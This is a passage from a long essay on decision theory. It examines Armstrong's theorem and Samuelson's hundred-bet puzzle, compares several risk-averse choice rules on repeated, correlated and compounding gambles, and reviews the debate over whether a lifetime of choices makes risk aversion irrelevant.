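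3. Suppose instead that the agent refuses more than a share ε of the gambles. The ones it keeps have a total mean below (1 − ε)nβ. Since the agent is not risk loving, it values them at no more than that mean.
4. By transitivity, accepting everything is better than refusing more than a share ε. So the agent's best package, whatever it is, contains at least a share 1 − ε of the gambles.

The same steps prove the second theorem, with the actual total mean in place of nβ. The proof also assumes that the agent prefers more guaranteed utility to less.

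The result is closer to the law of large numbers, although Armstrong described it as "a poor man's version of the central limit theorem". Under the central limit theorem, the total of many gambles is roughly normally distributed. Armstrong's result doesn't depend on this, because its proof uses only the mean and the standard deviation, so the gambles can have any mixture of shapes. They also don't need to be independent, because the variances of uncorrelated gambles add up too.

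### Samuelson's bet, from one to a hundred

A package of n of Samuelson's bets has a mean of 50n and a standard deviation of 150√n. The agent that subtracts half a standard deviation therefore gives it a score of

50n − 75√n,

which is positive when n is above 2.25. It refuses one bet or two and accepts three. The first bet adds 150 to the standard deviation, but the hundredth adds only about 7.5, because good and bad results increasingly cancel out. Each bet adds the same 50 to the mean.

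Four of the rules compared earlier give a single bet a score of −25, but they differ on larger packages.

| Number of bets | Mean | Mean − 0.5 standard deviations | Rank-dependent, r(p) = p² | Gul, β = 2 | Mean − variance/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −25 | −25 | −25 | −25 |
| 2 | 100 | −6.1 | −12.5 | 0 | −50 |
| 3 | 150 | 20.1 | 9.4 | 37.5 | −75 |
| 10 | 500 | 262.8 | 235.7 | 289.5 | −250 |
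| 100 | 5,000 | 4,250 | 4,155 | 4,345 | −2,500 |

Armstrong's theorem guarantees much less than the third column shows. For the standard-deviation rule, δ is 2ε, since a lottery scores above (1 − ε)μ exactly when half its standard deviation is less than εμ. To guarantee 90% acceptance, ε has to be 0.1 and δ 0.2, so n must be above (150/(0.2 × 50))² = 225. For 99%, n must be above 22,500, although the agent takes every bet once at least three are on offer.

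The bound is loose because step 3 values the smaller package at its full mean, as if it had no risk. With 225 bets, the whole package scores 10,125, and the proof compares this with a guaranteed 10,125, which is 90% of the total mean. But a real package of 202 bets, just under 90% of the total, scores only 9,034 because of its risk. The proof can't subtract this risk penalty, because the axioms allow for an agent that happens not to mind the risk in the smaller package.

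### Which rules satisfy the bound

A rule satisfies the standard deviation bound if its penalty for risk is never more than some fixed multiple k of the standard deviation σ. Then δ = ε/k is small enough. The standard-deviation rule satisfies the bound by definition. The p² rule subtracts half the average gap between two independent draws. The square of that gap averages 2σ², so the gap averages at most √2 σ, and the penalty is at most 0.71σ. Gul's rule subtracts β times the expected disappointment, which is never more than σ/2, so with β = 2 the penalty is at most σ.

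The median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, so it satisfies the bound, but it can be above the mean. A gamble with a 60% chance of 10 and a 40% chance of −10 has a mean of 2 and a median of 10, so an agent that ranks gambles by their median can be risk loving. The theorem's conclusion still holds for this agent, because an excess of at most one standard deviation also becomes negligible next to the total mean. Armstrong suspected that the second axiom could be weakened, and allowing such an excess is one way to do it. The agent's willingness to accept bets doesn't rise steadily with their number, though. If it uses the lower median where there are two, it refuses one of Samuelson's bets, accepts two, is indifferent to three and accepts four.

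Under the variance rule, which subtracts k times the variance from the mean μ, the penalty can be large relative to the mean even when the standard deviation is not. If the standard deviation is δμ, the penalty is kδ²μ², which exceeds any given fraction ε of the mean when μ is large enough, however small δ is. The rule's scores also add up over independent gambles, so n independent copies of a gamble score n times as much as one. Repetition therefore changes the size of the score but not its sign.

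The exponential expected-utility maximiser that Alaoui and Penta describe fails for the same reason. Its certainty equivalents also add up over independent gambles, so if it refuses one bet, it refuses any number of independent copies of it. But it satisfies the independence axiom, so Armstrong's description of the new conditions as "considerably weaker than Independence" is true only if U is the function whose expectation an expected-utility maximiser maximises.

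Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) prove in *Monotone Additive Statistics* that, for gambles with bounded payoffs, the only rules that add up in this way and respect stochastic dominance are the exponential certainty equivalents, for every degree of caution or recklessness, and weighted averages of them. The mean is the risk-neutral member of this family. The most cautious member values a gamble at its worst possible result. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the 1963 article about the bet, Samuelson mentions an agent of this kind, someone at the edge of subsistence who avoids any chance of loss. This person would refuse any number of bets, because the worst result of n bets is a loss of 100n, however unlikely that loss becomes.

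If we require aversion to spread instead of respect for dominance, and include all gambles with finite variance, only the variance rule is left. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics*, proves this by considering many independent copies of a gamble. An earlier result implies that, for bounded gambles with a mean of zero, a larger variance never gets a smaller penalty. Suppose two such gambles had the same variance but different penalties. With n copies of each, the difference in penalties would be n times as large. Adding one small gamble to the copies with the smaller penalty gives them the larger total variance, so their penalty should become at least as large too. But the small gamble adds only a fixed amount to the penalty, which can't make up a difference that grows with n. So the penalty depends on variance alone, and since it adds across independent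 gambles, it must be a multiple of the variance. If we also allow gambles with infinite variance, that multiple must be zero, and only the mean remains.

### Repeating a bet and shrinking it

Repetition and smaller stakes both seem to make a favourable bet safer, but they work on different agents. Smaller stakes make the bet acceptable to the variance agent, because the variance shrinks faster than the mean. They don't make it acceptable to the standard-deviation agent, because the standard deviation shrinks only as fast as the mean. Repetition makes the bet acceptable to the standard-deviation agent but not to the variance agent, because over n independent bets the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √n, while the variance grows as fast as the mean.

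| Offer | Mean − 0.5 standard deviations | Mean − variance/300 |
|---|---|---|
| One bet (win 200 or lose 100) | −25 | −25 |
| One bet at a hundredth of the size | −0.25 | 0.49 |
| 100 bets at full size | 4,250 | −2,500 |
| 100 bets at a hundredth of the size | 42.5 | 49.25 |

Both agents accept the last offer, which combines the two changes. Samuelson thought his colleague had confused it with the offer above it. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures doubles its largest possible loss. Each owner's risk falls only when the ships are divided among more owners. So Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2. An expected-utility maximiser with a smooth utility function will take some version of that offer. But an agent that dislikes the standard deviation has good reason to ask for a hundred bets at full size, which it values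 a hundred times as highly as the hundred small ones.

### When the results are correlated

If the bets tend to win and lose together, their results no longer cancel. Suppose every pair of Samuelson's bets has a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of n bets is then

150 √(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

For large n this is close to 150n√ρ, so it grows as fast as the mean. The agent that subtracts half a standard deviation accepts a package only when

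n(1 − 2.25ρ) > 2.25(1 − ρ).

If ρ is 4/9 or more, the left side is never positive and the agent refuses any number of bets. The correlation would be 4/9 if each bet had a two-thirds chance of depending on a single coin toss shared by all the bets, and otherwise depended on its own coin. At a correlation of 0.2, the agent accepts a package of four or more bets, and at 0.4 it accepts fourteen or more. Even when the agent accepts, adding more bets doesn't raise its value per bet to the mean. At a correlation of 0.1, a long series is worth about 26 per bet to the agent, compared with a mean of 50.

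Correlation is less of a problem if it fades over time. *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles* (Hammarlid, 2002) describes a process that gains 2 in each round spent in a good state and loses 1 in each round spent in a bad one. Its chance of being in the good state next round is 1/2 from the good state and 7/24 from the bad one. A round that follows a bad one has a mean of −1/8, but in the long run the process gains an average of 2/19 per round. The correlation between adjacent rounds is 5/24, and it is multiplied by 5/24 again for each further round of separation. The standard deviation therefore still grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. If the process starts in each state with its long-run frequency, the agent that subtracts half a standard deviation accepts any series of 72 rounds or more.

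### When the spread has no limit or the mean dwindles

Armstrong's cap K on the standard deviation prevents one gamble from dominating the total. The theorem is false without this cap. Suppose each of Samuelson's bets has three times the stakes of the one before. The last bet then makes up about two thirds of the total mean, and the total standard deviation is always more than 2.1 times the mean. The agent that subtracts half a standard deviation from the mean therefore refuses the package, however many bets it contains. Pruss (2022) cites a weaker condition, due to Kolmogorov, that is enough for the strong law of large numbers. The variances may grow, as long as the sum of the nth variance divided by n² is finite. Pruss notes that an infinite run of favourable bets can be disastrous when the law fails.

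A single gamble can also have infinite variance, if the probability of very large results falls too slowly as their size grows. The standard-deviation rule then gives it a score of minus infinity, however many times it is repeated. This is partly a defect of the rule. If the mean is finite, the average gap between two draws is also finite, so the p² rule gives a finite score. For some of these gambles, the spread of the total grows like n to the power 2/3 instead of the square root of n. A thousand of them have 100 times the spread of one, compared with about 32 times in the ordinary case. The mean is a thousand times as large, so the p² agent accepts the gambles once there are enough of them.

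If a gamble's payoff has no mean, repeating the gamble does not help under any of these rules. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The average of a million independent draws from it has the same distribution as a single draw. Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that the evidence supports a distribution of roughly this kind for the value of humanity's future, so the problem may arise in practice.

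The requirement that every mean is above a fixed β rules out series of gambles whose means shrink towards zero. Suppose the standard deviation stays at 150 but the ith gamble has a mean of 50/i. The total mean of n gambles then grows like the logarithm of n, far more slowly than the standard deviation, so the score of the package goes to minus infinity. Means of 50/√i are the borderline. The total mean is then close to 100√n for large n and the penalty is 75√n, so the agent accepts a long enough series but never values it at much more than a quarter of its mean.

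### When utilities do not add up

Adding lotteries means adding their utilities, which is wrong for many outcomes. It works if U counts lives saved, since two gambles that each save ten lives save twenty together, but a second house may be worth much less than the first. *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (2023) makes this point about the utilities that the standard theory derives from single bets. Suppose someone chooses n times between reward A, worth α, and reward B, worth 1/2. If the utilities added up, choosing A k times would be worth αk + (n − k)/2, so the person should make the same choice every time, however large n is. This can't be true in general, because the law of large numbers makes the total from many risky rewards almost certain. We should assign utilities to the totals instead.

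The most serious failures occur when gains and losses compound. Consider a gamble that raises the agent's wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. Each round raises expected wealth by 5%, so after a hundred rounds the expectation is about 131 times the starting wealth. But a head and a tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so fifty of each leave the agent with about half a percent of what it had. The agent's chance of being ahead after a hundred rounds is about 14%. A textbook by Herman Chernoff and Lincoln Moses advised repeating any game with a favourable expectation, and *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) uses a compounding gamble like this one to show that the advice is wrong.

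This example doesn't refute the theorem, because wealth here is not a sum of independent results. The logarithm of wealth is such a sum, but it falls by about 0.05 per round on average. If the agent's underlying utility is the logarithm of wealth, the gamble is unfavourable from the first round, and repeating it lowers expected utility further.

If underlying utility is wealth itself, an expected-utility maximiser should play because of rare, lucky runs, not because of the law of large numbers. Most of the expected wealth after a hundred rounds comes from runs with around 71 heads, and only about one run in 60,000 has that many or more. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for expected-utility maximisers whose aversion to risking a given proportion of their wealth is the same however wealthy they are. Over a long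 horizon, a single frequency of good and bad rounds determines their best choice, and it is usually not the typical one. For moderately risk-averse agents it has more good rounds than the typical frequency, and for very risk-averse agents it has fewer. The engineer John Kelly recommended in 1956 that long-run investors plan for the typical frequency. Paul Samuelson spent years arguing that most expected-utility maximisers should not, and these results support his argument.

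### The package and the single bet

Armstrong's theorem applies to an agent that chooses the best package from everything on offer. An agent that considers each of Samuelson's bets as if it were the only one refuses all hundred and gains nothing, although by its own rule the package is worth 4,250. An expected-utility maximiser whose utilities add up across bets makes the same choices whether it considers them separately or together. Without independence, Armstrong writes, the agent has to consider the lotteries "as a whole". What counts as the whole is a separate question, and Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, considers whether it might be an agent's entire life.

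Organisations have the same problem when they delegate. Mu and colleagues imagine a firm whose employees each choose between gambles on its behalf, without knowing what the others choose. They prove that the combined result is guaranteed not to be stochastically dominated only if all the employees follow the same additive rule. If every employee follows the p² rule, each choice may be sensible on its own, but some combinations of choices will give the firm a total that is worse by any standard than another it could have had.

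### Samuelson's theorem

Samuelson's own conclusion in 1963 was the opposite of Armstrong's. He proved that if an expected-utility maximiser would refuse a bet at every level of wealth within some range, it must also refuse any series of such bets that keeps it within that range. For this result to apply to a hundred bets, the agent must refuse a single bet at every level from 9,900 below its present wealth to 19,800 above it, because the first ninety-nine bets could leave it anywhere between those limits.

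The proof works backwards from the last bet. Whatever happens in the first ninety-nine bets, the agent would rather not play the hundredth, so it prefers ninety-nine bets to a hundred. By the same reasoning, it prefers ninety-eight to ninety-nine, and so on down to none. Samuelson's informal version seems to start with the agent refusing the first bet. Buchak objected that an agent might accept the first bet if it knows that others will follow. Stefánsson's version avoids this objection by starting with the last bet.

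The agent that subtracts half a standard deviation shows where the argument depends on the independence axiom. After winning one bet, it has 200, and a second bet would lower its score to 175. After losing, it has −100, and a second bet would lower its score to −125. Either way it would rather stop. But before the first bet, two bets score −6.1 and one scores −25, so it prefers two to one. Once the first bet is settled, a second adds risk whatever the result, but beforehand a win on either bet could offset a loss on the other.

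This agent violates a principle that Stefánsson calls event-wise dominance. Under this principle, if an agent prefers one option given each of several events, and exactly one of those events must happen, it should prefer that option overall. A weaker principle, state-wise dominance, applies only when the events are specific enough to settle every result, and it doesn't support Samuelson's proof because the extra bet wins in some states. Event-wise dominance is very close to independence, so anyone who thinks the Allais choices are reasonable already has grounds to reject it. Stefánsson concludes that Samuelson's proof can't show that refusing one bet and accepting a hundred is irrational, since it assumes most of what is in dispute. This seems right, though it leaves open whether such an agent can carry out its plan when the bets come one at a time.

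*The Law of Large Numbers and the Attractiveness of Compound Gambles* (Chew and Epstein, 1988) had already shown that a risk-averse agent who doesn't maximize expected utility can refuse a gamble at every level of wealth yet accept many independent copies of it. The standard-deviation and p² rules are simple examples. Under either rule, adding a constant to every outcome changes no comparison, so an agent who refuses a single bet at one level of wealth refuses it at every level.

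Samuelson's colleague gave the less careful reason that he was virtually sure to come out ahead in a hundred bets. The chance of losing money is indeed only about 1 in 2,300. But Samuelson pointed out that always choosing the option more likely to leave one better off leads to circular preferences. Let X be a 51% chance of a small gain and a 49% chance of a large loss, and let Z be a 51% chance of a small loss and a 49% chance of a large gain. This criterion ranks X above doing nothing, and doing nothing above Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z beats X about 74% of the time, so the criterion also ranks Z above X. The rules in the table above avoid this because they give each package a single score.

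### Expected-utility maximisers who accept the hundred bets

Samuelson's premise is stronger than it looks. He warned in a footnote that the theorem does not cover someone who would accept a single bet if richer and for whom losses never become infinitely bad. Such a person might well accept a long series of bets. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argued that this is the usual case, so someone can satisfy independence and still, like the colleague, reject one bet but accept many.

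A simple example is an agent that weights each unit lost below its present wealth two and a half times as heavily as a unit gained. One of Samuelson's bets then has an expected utility of 100 − 125 = −25, so the agent refuses it. Two bets together give a 1/4 chance of winning 400, a 1/2 chance of winning 100 and a 1/4 chance of losing 200. Their expected utility is 100 + 50 − 125 = 25, so the agent accepts. Samuelson's theorem doesn't apply, because the agent would accept a single bet if it were already 100 ahead. The agent is cautious because its utility function has a kink at its present wealth, and combining more bets moves most of the possible results away from that kink.

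An agent has Ross's eventual acceptance property if, for any series of independent gambles whose means all exceed some positive number, there is a finite length at which it accepts the series. According to Hammarlid, Ross found that this holds for a class of utility functions in which the disutility of a loss grows no faster than exponentially with its size. Hammarlid's own results, which concern particular pairs of agents and gambles, explain this limit. The probability that a long series of favourable bets ends in a loss falls exponentially with its length, so the agent eventually accepts as long as the disutility of a loss grows at a slower exponential rate.

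For Samuelson's bet, the critical rate γ solves

½e^(−200γ) + ½e^(100γ) = 1,

so γ is a hundredth of the logarithm of the golden ratio, or about 0.0048. This is also the value of α at which the exponential agent switches from accepting the bet to refusing it. An agent whose disutility grows more slowly than that, and who always has something further to gain, will accept a long enough series even if it refuses one bet.

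*The assessment of large compounds of independent gambles* (Hellwig 1995) comes closest to Armstrong's conclusion within expected utility theory. It gives conditions under which an agent choosing between many independent copies of one gamble and the same number of another prefers the gamble with the higher mean, provided the number of copies is large enough. One sufficient condition is that the agent's aversion to gambles of a fixed size approaches zero as its wealth becomes very large, whether positive or negative.

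In standard economic models, utility is defined only for positive wealth, and it often falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, shows that a larger package of bets can then require more wealth to accept. If utility is −1/W, where W is total wealth, an agent needs at least $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets, but $1,103 to accept eleven. Eleven losses would total $1,100, so almost any agent who can cover the worst case accepts the package, but no agent who refuses a single bet does.

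When the bets are less generous, the effect extends to people who could easily cover their losses. Whelan also considers a somewhat less risk-averse agent who is offered an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. With $1,719, this agent is barely willing to take twelve such bets and would rather take six.

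## Whether a lifetime of choices makes risk attitudes irrelevant

Everyone makes thousands of risky choices over a lifetime, but rarely many at once. Taking an unreliable train, trying a new restaurant and buying shares are all gambles, mostly small and mostly independent. If a lifetime of such choices counts as one package, an agent that dislikes spread should treat most of them much as an expected-utility maximiser would. Thoma concludes that Buchak's rank-dependent theory of rational choice is then hardly an alternative to expected utility.

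### From one bet to a whole life

Thoma starts from the common view that an agent's description of a decision should include everything that could change its preference between the options. Decision theorists call such a description a grand-world problem, and a coarser one a small-world problem. Nobody can think through a grand-world problem, but the philosopher James Joyce holds that a small-world decision is rational only to the extent that the agent has good reason to believe it would decide the same way in the grand world.

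An expected-utility maximiser whose utilities add across choices can ignore later independent gambles, but an agent following the p² rule can't. Suppose that taking the train has the payoffs of Samuelson's bet, while cycling is safe. An agent that plans two journeys will cycle both times, because two bets score −12.5. If it plans three journeys, it will take the train every time, because three bets score 9.4. If the third choice is instead where to have lunch, and the riskier restaurant has the same payoffs, the agent will still take all three risks, although lunch has no effect on how the journeys turn out.

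Thoma also assumes that the agent is resolute, meaning that it picks the best plan for the whole series and carries it out even when it would later prefer to stop. Many critics of expected utility accept this assumption because it protects their agents from certain losses in sequences of choices. Suppose the agent is offered Samuelson's bet on each of a hundred consecutive days. Under the p² rule, the plan of accepting every bet is worth 4,155 (Thoma prints 4,004.56, a slip that doesn't affect the argument), or about 42 per bet. A single bet on its own is worth −25.

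Buchak had already shown that the value per gamble approaches the mean as the number of repetitions grows. Real life isn't a series of identical bets, so Thoma has to speculate that many different small gambles will have much the same effect. If they do, Samuelson's colleague can't appeal to Buchak's theory to justify refusing the single bet. Thoma remarks that he was probably playing less favourable gambles every day by keeping some of his retirement savings in stocks.

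The argument applies to any rule under which an agent refuses one bet but accepts a hundred of them, including the standard-deviation rule and Gul's. It does not apply to the variance rule or to exponential expected utility, because under these rules repeating a bet does not change whether the agent accepts it.

### The dilemma for narrow framing

A defender of Buchak's theory could reject the grand-world standard and let agents frame their choices narrowly, considering one or a few at a time. Thoma replies that the theory then allows almost any behaviour. An agent with r(p) = p^1.7 that considers Samuelson's hundred bets one at a time values each at about −8 and refuses them all. A far more cautious agent, with r(p) = p⁴, that considers the bets together values them at roughly 3,460 and accepts them all, so an observer would think it was the bolder of the two.

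This is awkward because Buchak presents r as a fairly stable trait that reflects how the agent balances prudence against venturesomeness. If agents may frame their choices or abandon their plans as they like, r neither predicts what they will do nor determines what they should do. So the defender must choose between a theory that matches expected utility for small gambles and one that gives little guidance about them.

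Narrow framing would be less of a problem if people grouped their choices in a regular way. Someone who always judges each bet on its own is predictable, and r describes that person's behaviour well enough. Thoma allows for this possibility, but whether people are that regular is an empirical question.

### How people treat single and repeated bets

Benartzi and Thaler (1999), in *Risk Aversion or Myopia?*, asked people whether they would play a simple win-or-lose gamble several times. The size of the possible loss on a single play affected their answers even when the distribution of the total outcome stayed the same. Many who declined the series accepted it once they saw that distribution. Workers also put more of their retirement savings into stocks when they saw long-term rather than one-year rates of return.

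The usual explanation is myopic loss aversion, which means that people feel losses more than gains and check their results often. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997), investors learned from experience how their choices turned out. Those who received the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least money.

Some later replications failed, but the effect has also appeared with smaller returns that compound over longer horizons. Klos (2013), in *Myopic loss aversion*, found that people no longer tended to judge the bets separately when they stated a certainty equivalent for a series instead of choosing whether to play it. Klos also attributes part of the effect to presentation, since long-term returns are easier to grasp when someone has already calculated them. The people who changed their minds in Benartzi and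 Thaler's experiment may not have known the likely outcomes of the series, so their first answer is poor evidence of a settled dislike of spread.

*Revealing Choice Bracketing* tested framing more directly by giving people several decisions at once and repeating some of them alongside different decisions. A broad framer chooses the combination with the best total, while a narrow framer makes each decision the same way whatever the others are. Across three experiments, the results ruled out broad framing for 85–100% of subjects, even with some allowance for error. Narrow framing fitted 40–43%, and 45–57% fitted neither pattern. Hardly anyone comes close to the grand-world standard, but the results also count against the defender of narrow framing, because about half of the subjects didn't consistently frame their choices narrowly either.

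### When the agent cannot bind its later selves

Stefánsson (2020), in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, accepts that an agent should take its future gambles into account, but denies that this will lead it to accept those gambles. An agent can't make tomorrow's choice today, though it can intend to accept tomorrow's bet and can sometimes remove the option of refusing. Stefánsson therefore treats the hundred moments of choice as a hundred players in a game who have the same preferences but each control only one bet.

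The last player faces a single bet, because the other ninety-nine are already settled, and it prefers to refuse whatever the outcome of those bets. The ninety-ninth player foresees this, so it also faces a single bet and refuses. The same reasoning applies to each earlier player, back to the first. Every player refuses, although at the start they would all have preferred a plan of accepting every bet. The last player is in a prisoner's dilemma, in which refusing is better for it whatever the others do. Stefánsson compares the outcome to the tragedy of the commons, where herders each act sensibly but collectively ruin their pasture.

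If this is right, narrow and broad framers refuse the same bets, so we can predict their choices without knowing how they frame them. That answers part of Thoma's dilemma, but it leaves the agent worse off by its own standards. Before the first bet, an agent following the p² rule would pay up to 4,155 to commit itself to taking all hundred bets.

The agent needs to commit itself only to the last bet. If the hundredth bet is certain to go ahead, the ninety-ninth player chooses between one unresolved bet, worth −25, and two, worth −12.5, so it accepts. The ninety-eighth then chooses between two bets and three, and accepts as well. Every further bet also adds value, so all the earlier players accept too.

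Thoma points out that real life seldom has a known last bet. Without one, the backward reasoning can't start, and an agent that expects to accept many similar bets later has good reason to accept today's. But refusing every bet is also a stable policy, because an agent that expects its later selves to refuse has only today's bet to consider, and it refuses that too.

Stefánsson thinks it is never rational to choose against what one truly prefers at the time, as a resolute agent would at the hundredth bet. He adds that anyone who disagrees will find it hard to explain why people in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma should not be resolute too. Some defenders of resolute choice, such as Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, may accept that people in that dilemma should be resolute.

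### Moral choices, and everyone else's

In moral decisions the underlying utility is easier to identify, because it might be the number of lives saved. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* (2021), imagines that 1,000 people in a city have a deadly disease. One response has an even chance of saving all of them or nobody, and the other is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the safe response, and so would an agent following the p² rule, which values the risky one at 250 lives. But if the same choice came up a hundred times, always choosing the risky response would have less than a 3% chance of saving fewer people than always choosing the safe one. The p² agent prefers the risky policy once there are eight such choices.

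Zhao argues that in a long enough series of independent choices, any agent who isn't extraordinarily risk-averse prefers to take the option with the higher expected value every time. The choices don't have to be alike, as long as none outweighs the rest. A resolute agent should then maximise expected moral value in each choice.

The series can also include other people's choices, which extends the argument to rare decisions that no one person repeats. A disease agency may face an epidemic of this kind only once, but agencies around the world face hundreds of comparable decisions. Zhao's version of rule consequentialism has each agent follow the rule that would produce the most preferable distribution of results if everyone followed it, and here that rule is to maximise expected value. But an agency that can't influence the others still prefers, by its own standards, to be the one that plays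 safe. Zhao answers that the agency would be claiming an exemption it has no grounds to deny others. That is a moral reason, and it will persuade only those who already think morality consists of rules for everyone.

A related argument relies on evidential decision theory instead of rules. This theory judges an act by what it would be evidence for, as well as by what it would cause. Wilkinson's *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (2022) argues that the theory implies risk neutrality in moral decisions, given plausible assumptions about the world.

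Zhao's claim about long series needs a stronger condition than the one he gives. He builds on Ross's theorem about accepting favourable gambles, which requires of the utility function U that

U(x)e^(ax) → 0 as x → −∞, for every a > 0.

In words, the disutility of losses must grow more slowly than any exponential. Zhao calls agents that fail this condition extraordinarily risk-averse. One such agent has the utility function U(x) = −4^(−x), where x is in dollars, and would rather lose five dollars for certain than face a one-in-1,000 chance of losing ten.

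But the condition restricts only losses, and the disease case has none. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility, where saving x lives has utility 1 − e^(−x/1000) and utility is linear for losses. This agent satisfies Zhao's condition, yet the safe response has an expected utility of 0.330 and the risky one 0.316. After n repetitions, expected utility falls short of 1 by 0.670ⁿ under the safe policy and 0.684ⁿ under the risky one, so the agent prefers the safe policy for every n. Choosing between two series of gains differs from choosing whether to accept gambles or do nothing, because the agent gets richer as either series grows and may still be just as cautious.

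Zhao could fairly call this agent extraordinary too. Once it has saved 10,000 people, it values saving another thousand about 1/22,000 as much as saving the first thousand, which is a strange view of human lives. Hellwig's condition rules the agent out because the agent never becomes less cautious as it saves more people.

### Wilkinson's four theorems

Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (2022), replaces Thoma's speculation with theorems, then uses the limits of those theorems to defend risk aversion. Expected value means the mean of underlying utility, and u is the additional function that a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser applies to underlying utility, like Alaoui and Penta's g. Suppose L has a higher expected value than M.

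- Theorem 1: an expected-utility maximiser prefers n plays of L to n plays of M, once n is large enough.
- Theorem 2: so does an agent that follows a rank-dependent rule with a continuous r.
- Theorem 3: an expected-utility maximiser prefers even a single play of L to a single play of M, if enough other gambles follow whichever it chooses.
- Theorem 4: the same is true of an agent that follows a rank-dependent rule with a continuous r.

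Theorems 1 and 3 require absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, to either rise steadily or fall steadily with wealth. Absolute risk aversion measures how sharply u bends relative to its slope. The condition excludes the exponential agent, whose absolute risk aversion is constant. In Theorems 3 and 4, each later gamble must have some variance, but no more than a fixed cap.

The preprint's condition for Theorem 1 is too weak. Take

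u(x) = −e^(−x) − e^(−2x).

This agent's absolute risk aversion falls steadily as it gets richer, but only from 2 towards 1. Suppose that it can take n independent even-chance bets that each win 2 or lose 1, with a mean of 0.5. The expected utility of taking them all is about −1.43ⁿ − 3.70ⁿ, which is always below the −2 it gets by refusing. So it refuses any number of them, although Theorem 1 implies that it should accept a long enough series. The proof assumes that very bad totals are negligible because they become so unlikely, but for this agent their disutility grows faster than their probability shrinks.

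The same agent is a counterexample to Theorem 3, because adding the bet to any other independent gambles multiplies their two negative terms by 1.43 and 3.70. Hellwig's condition and the one Zhao takes from Ross both exclude this agent.

Theorem 4 has a smaller gap. It holds only if the total variance of the gambles grows without limit. If the later gambles shrink quickly enough, their combined spread stays small however many there are, and the p² agent keeps refusing Samuelson's bet. With these repairs, the general conclusion still holds for the p² rule, because Theorem 2 holds whenever the payoffs are bounded, and real decisions do keep adding risk.

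### How many choices are enough

None of the theorems gives a number that fits inside a human life. For the p² rule it is easy to find one. If a risky option has a mean advantage of Δ over a safe one, and a standard deviation of σ, then n independent choices of the risky option gain nΔ in the mean and incur a penalty of about σ√n/√π. The risky plan wins when n is greater than about

σ² / (πΔ²).

| Repeated choice | Mean advantage of the risk | Standard deviation | Choices needed under the p² rule |
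|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson's bet or nothing | 50 | 150 | 3 |
| Zhao's risky response or 400 lives for sure | 100 | 500 | 8 |
| A 1% chance of 101 cures or one cure for sure | 0.01 | 10.05 | About 321,000 |

The last row is Wilkinson's main example. A donor can pay for one operation that is certain to cure one person's blindness, or fund lobbying with a 1% chance of curing 101 people. The p² agent values 10,000 of these gambles at about 9,533 cures, less than the 10,000 it could get for certain. The preprint gives their value as about 10,100, which is actually their mean. According to the preprint, the agent also prefers the gamble from 11 repetitions on, but 11 is the smallest number of gambles worth more than *one* sure cure, and they should be compared with 11 sure cures.

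The correction strengthens Wilkinson's case against Thoma. A donor who faced this choice every day for 80 years would face it about 29,000 times. If nothing else in the donor's life were risky, the best lifetime plan under the p² rule would still be to pay for the operation every time.

Expected-utility maximisers prefer the gamble after far fewer repetitions in this example. Wilkinson finds that it overtakes the sure cure after 2,540 repetitions if u is the square root of the number of cures, and after about 5,060 if u is the logarithm of that number plus one. For the logarithmic agent, the certainty equivalent of the gambles settles at about 50 cures below their mean as the number of gambles grows. An advantage of 0.01 cures per choice makes up that gap after about 5,000 choices. Under the p² rule, the gap keeps growing with the square root of the number of choices, so the same advantage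 takes far longer to exceed it.

### Where the rules still disagree

An agent can keep disagreeing with a risk-neutral one over any number of choices, even though the value it assigns per gamble approaches the mean. Suppose each choice is between curing one person for certain and an even chance of curing two people or nobody. Both options have a mean of one cure, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them. An agent following the p² rule values 10,000 of the gambles together at about 9,944 cures. The difference per choice has shrunk from 0.5 for a single gamble to about 0.006, but the total difference has grown from 0.5 to about 56, and the agent prefers the sure option however many choices it faces.

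High stakes are a more important exception. Suppose an agent following the p² rule will later take 10,000 gambles, each with an even chance of 2 or nothing. The total has a standard deviation of 100. Adding Samuelson's bet to these gambles raises the score by about 3, so the agent accepts it. Adding a bet with ten times the stakes, to win 2,000 or lose 1,000, lowers the score by about 222, so the agent rejects it. However many gambles come later, the agent will judge a large enough bet almost as if it stood alone.

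Wilkinson's examples of rare, large decisions include Harry Truman's choice to use nuclear weapons and Norman Borlaug's choice to develop new kinds of wheat. Thoma limits her conclusion to small stakes, but holds that agreement there is enough to show that Buchak's theory offers no real alternative. Wilkinson objects that nobody would dismiss a moral theory because it agrees with its rivals about everyday choices. This seems right, since such agreement matters little when the theories disagree about whether to start a war.

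Agents can also be more cautious than the p² rule. For any fixed number of choices between a sure thing and a gamble like those in the table, there is some r cautious enough that an agent with it still prefers the sure thing. Wilkinson argues that such attitudes aren't really extreme, since an agent needs them to be mildly cautious in each decision of a long series. This is plausible for the cure example, where the p² rule is already cautious enough for any human lifetime.

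An agent with r(p) = pˣ would need an x above 1,000 to refuse a package of a hundred of Samuelson's bets. With x = 1,000, it would value a 99% chance of winning 1,000, and otherwise nothing, at about 0.04. So this reply doesn't work for the case that started the debate, in which an agent refuses a generous small bet every time. It works when the risky option is only slightly better on average than the safe one.

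The remaining exception is someone near the end of life, who has too few decisions left for the risks to even out. Zhao concedes that such a person may have no reason to maximise expected moral value. A young doctor and an old one with the same attitude to risk could then face the same epidemic and be right to choose differently. Zhao replies that past commitments, such as promises, often affect what we should do, but still finds the result uncomfortable and suggests it may count against risk aversion itself.

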